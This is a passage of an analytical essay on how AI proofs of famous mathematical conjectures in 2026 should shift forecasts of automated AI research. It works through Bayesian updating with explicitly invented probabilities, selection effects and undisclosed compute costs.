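Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could cause human extinction, expects the methods behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to make AI very good at anything people can "definitely test". He thinks this includes making better AI (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. A weapon needs about 90%, but the same equipment might be able to reach that level.

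His argument depends on how much of AI research people can test. Lean can easily check a proposed proof of VP ≠ VNP, so a model can make thousands of failed attempts and lose only computing time. Some AI research is similarly easy to check. Researchers can measure within minutes whether a program runs faster on a given chip. But to learn whether a new training method will still help in a model 100 times as large, they may have to train that model. To make a model more honest, they first have to agree on what to measure.

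TasteVal supports this distinction, since older models seemed to do worse relative to the experts when they had no scores to work from. The ability therefore probably carries over well to AI research with a clear score, and less well to AI research without one.

De Neufville similarly reasoned from the models' success in mathematics to political forecasting, but he also had direct evidence of how well AI forecasts. In July the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own test, and an AI company he works with had come third in a forecasting tournament that spring. Without those results, success in mathematics would have been a much weaker reason to expect good political forecasts.

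The METR and TasteVal results are direct, though imperfect, evidence about AI research. Someone who knows them learns little more about it from a theorem about polynomials, just as an employer who has watched a programmer work for a month learns little more about her programming from her chess rating.

### Whether ideas are the main limit

Proving a theorem requires no experiments, so the proofs are no evidence of how much the need for experiments slows AI research. Forecasters have to judge that from what happens inside AI companies, and Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree most about this.

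METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute that Anthropic used for experiments. Tadepalli considers it extremely likely that Anthropic gave its researchers more chips as they became more productive, since a company has good reason to do so. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experimental compute relative to its earlier trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the extra experimental compute to explain roughly as much of the acceleration as help from AI does.

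That figure alone is not enough to support his conclusion. For two causes to contribute equally to a doubling of the pace, each has to multiply it by about 1.41. If each doubling of experimental compute multiplies the pace by 1.24, Anthropic would need about three times as much experimental compute as the trend predicts. This is possible, but the company has not published the numbers.

Tadepalli also doubts the reports from Anthropic's staff of speed-ups of up to 12 times. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would be worth a 50-fold increase in staff, so Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. He suspects that most researchers at Anthropic would reject this trade.

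OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to people working only about 1.3 times as fast. But the survey leaves out any help that researchers were already getting from GPT-5.2, which solved an open Erdős problem in January 2026. The total speedup from AI is therefore probably higher than 1.3, as Tadepalli expects, but it may still be far below 7.

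His other evidence is that Google DeepMind has caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its new Gemini models did very well on public tests in autumn 2026. Many people, including Tadepalli, had expected the other two companies to stay ahead because they had better internal models to help with their research. DeepMind's results suggest that help from AI did not yet decide which company was ahead, though DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

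The dispute matters for the forecast dates. If much of the acceleration came from extra chips, it could fade when Anthropic can no longer add them as quickly, and the forecasts for 2027 would then be too early. If most of it came from AI, better models should produce further acceleration.

### Whether automation is near

Even if AI has original ideas and can use them in AI research, that alone does not mean automation is near. The proofs show what AI can do at its best, on a problem that suits it. To replace a whole team of researchers, AI also has to be good enough at the parts of the job it does worst, such as deciding what to work on or noticing that a test measures the wrong thing. METR found that AI working alone still fell short in the most important parts of model training.

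But people have often overestimated how long such weaknesses will last, as Daniel Litt did when he bet against AI in mathematics. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 requires AI to overcome its weaknesses in AI research within about a year.

### A worked example

One can make the effect of the proofs on a forecast more precise with some numbers. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

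Suppose someone gives even odds that AI will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. The proof should raise this probability only if it was more likely to appear in a world where automation arrives by then than in one where it does not. The likelihood ratio is the proof's probability in the first case divided by its probability in the second. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

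Suppose Anna has seen no earlier AI result in mathematics. She thinks an AI proof of VP ≠ VNP by November 2026 had a 10% chance if automation is near and a 1% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 10, so her odds that automation is near rise from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of about 91%.

Ben already knew about the AI results of October and earlier in November, including those on the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. They had convinced him that AI could prove famous conjectures whether or not automation was near, so another proof surprises him much less. He gives it a probability of 30% if automation is near and 20% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so his odds that automation is near change from 1:1 to 3:2, or a probability of 60%.

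Anna and Ben both start at 50%, but Ben's 50% already takes the earlier results into account, so he must have been more sceptical before he heard of them. Suppose he thought those results had a 30% chance of happening if automation is near and a 4% chance if it is not, which is a likelihood ratio of 7.5. His odds before he heard of them must then have been 1:7.5, or about 12%, for him to end up at 50%.

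If Ben had heard about the proof before any of the other results, he would have used Anna's figures of 10% and 1%, and his probability would have risen from 12% to 57%. The earlier results would then have surprised him much less. The probability of the proof and the earlier results together is 30% × 30% = 9% if automation is near and 4% × 20% = 0.8% if it is not. Dividing these by 10% and 1% gives probabilities of 90% and 80% for the earlier results once Ben knows about the proof. The likelihood ratio is only 1.125, so the earlier results would move him from 57% to 60%.

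| Order in which Ben hears the news | Start | After the first news | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier results, then the proof | 12% | 50% | 60% |
| The proof, then the earlier results | 12% | 57% | 60% |

The proof adds 45 percentage points if Ben hears of it first and 10 if he hears of it later, but he ends at 60% either way. The total depends only on how probable all the results were together, 9% against 0.8%, which is the same in any order. Whichever result comes first accounts for most of the increase, because it also makes the others less surprising.

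Anna therefore shouldn't apply her ratio of 10 to every new theorem. If she did, she would go from 50% to 99% after two theorems and to 99.9% after three, even if the same model had proved all three and she had learned almost nothing from the second and third.

Ben's 60% may still be too high for someone who also knows about METR and TasteVal. Given their direct evidence about AI research, the probability of the proof should differ less between a future where research is automated and one where it isn't. If those probabilities are 25% and 22%, for example, the proof would raise a forecast of 50% only to 53%. A change of a few points seems about right for a well-informed forecaster.

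Ben should also have been ready to lower his forecast. The probabilities of no proof appearing by the same date were 70% and 80%, so its absence would have lowered his forecast from 50% to about 47%. Such small reductions are easy to forget because a month without a proof makes no headlines. Forgetting them would produce the kind of asymmetry Tadepalli notices in people's reactions to AI news, which he finds "suspiciously asymmetric".

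### Selected successes

Anna's figures of 10% and 1% assume that someone had picked VP ≠ VNP in advance as a test of AI. Nobody seems to have done so, and she heard about the problem because AI had solved it. According to Yudkowsky, the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had named it for decades as the result that would show AI was becoming dangerous. He thinks this answers the objection that AI had only solved whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. That answer is much weaker for VP ≠ VNP.

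Suppose, for example, that AI companies tried 30 equally famous problems. Each had a 10% chance of being solved if automation is near and a 1% chance if it is not, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is then about 96% if automation is near and 26% if it is not. If Anna learns only that AI solved at least one of the 30, her probability that automation is near rises from 50% to 79%, rather than 91%.

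The failures can make an even bigger difference. If she learns that AI solved exactly one of the 30 problems, her probability of near automation falls to 39%, because near automation would usually have produced about three successes. If AI solved two, it rises to 87%. A famous proof can therefore count for or against near automation, depending on what else the companies tried.

AI solved far more than one famous problem in the autumn of 2026, so the failures are unlikely to reverse the conclusion. But outsiders cannot calculate how strong the evidence is without knowing how many failures there were, and neither company has published a solve rate for November.

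### Undisclosed effort

Neither company has disclosed how much computing power its proof of VP ≠ VNP required. If Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on it, the proof might have been fairly likely even if automated research was not near. If Anna raised her 1% to 5% for this reason and kept her 10% unchanged, her likelihood ratio would fall to 2 and her final probability to 67%. If the proof cost only a few thousand dollars, her original ratio may have been too low.

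Some evidence suggests that large budgets are not always necessary. University researchers used a released model for their spanning tree algorithm, and VentureBeat reports that a 16-year-old solved some combinatorial conjectures with her own AI system, run from a laptop. These problems may have been much easier than VP ≠ VNP, though. The cost of difficult results also affects whether research is automated, since a company has less reason to replace its researchers if AI costs more than they do.

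### The second proof

OpenAI's proof adds much less evidence than the first proof, because one company's success makes the other's likely whether or not automation is near. The companies seem to work on the same famous problems, and both models could use OpenAI's October papers. If Anna puts the chance of a second success at 60% when automation is near and 50% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 and OpenAI's proof moves her only from 91% to 92%. If the two proofs were completely independent, she could multiply her odds by 10 twice and reach 99%.
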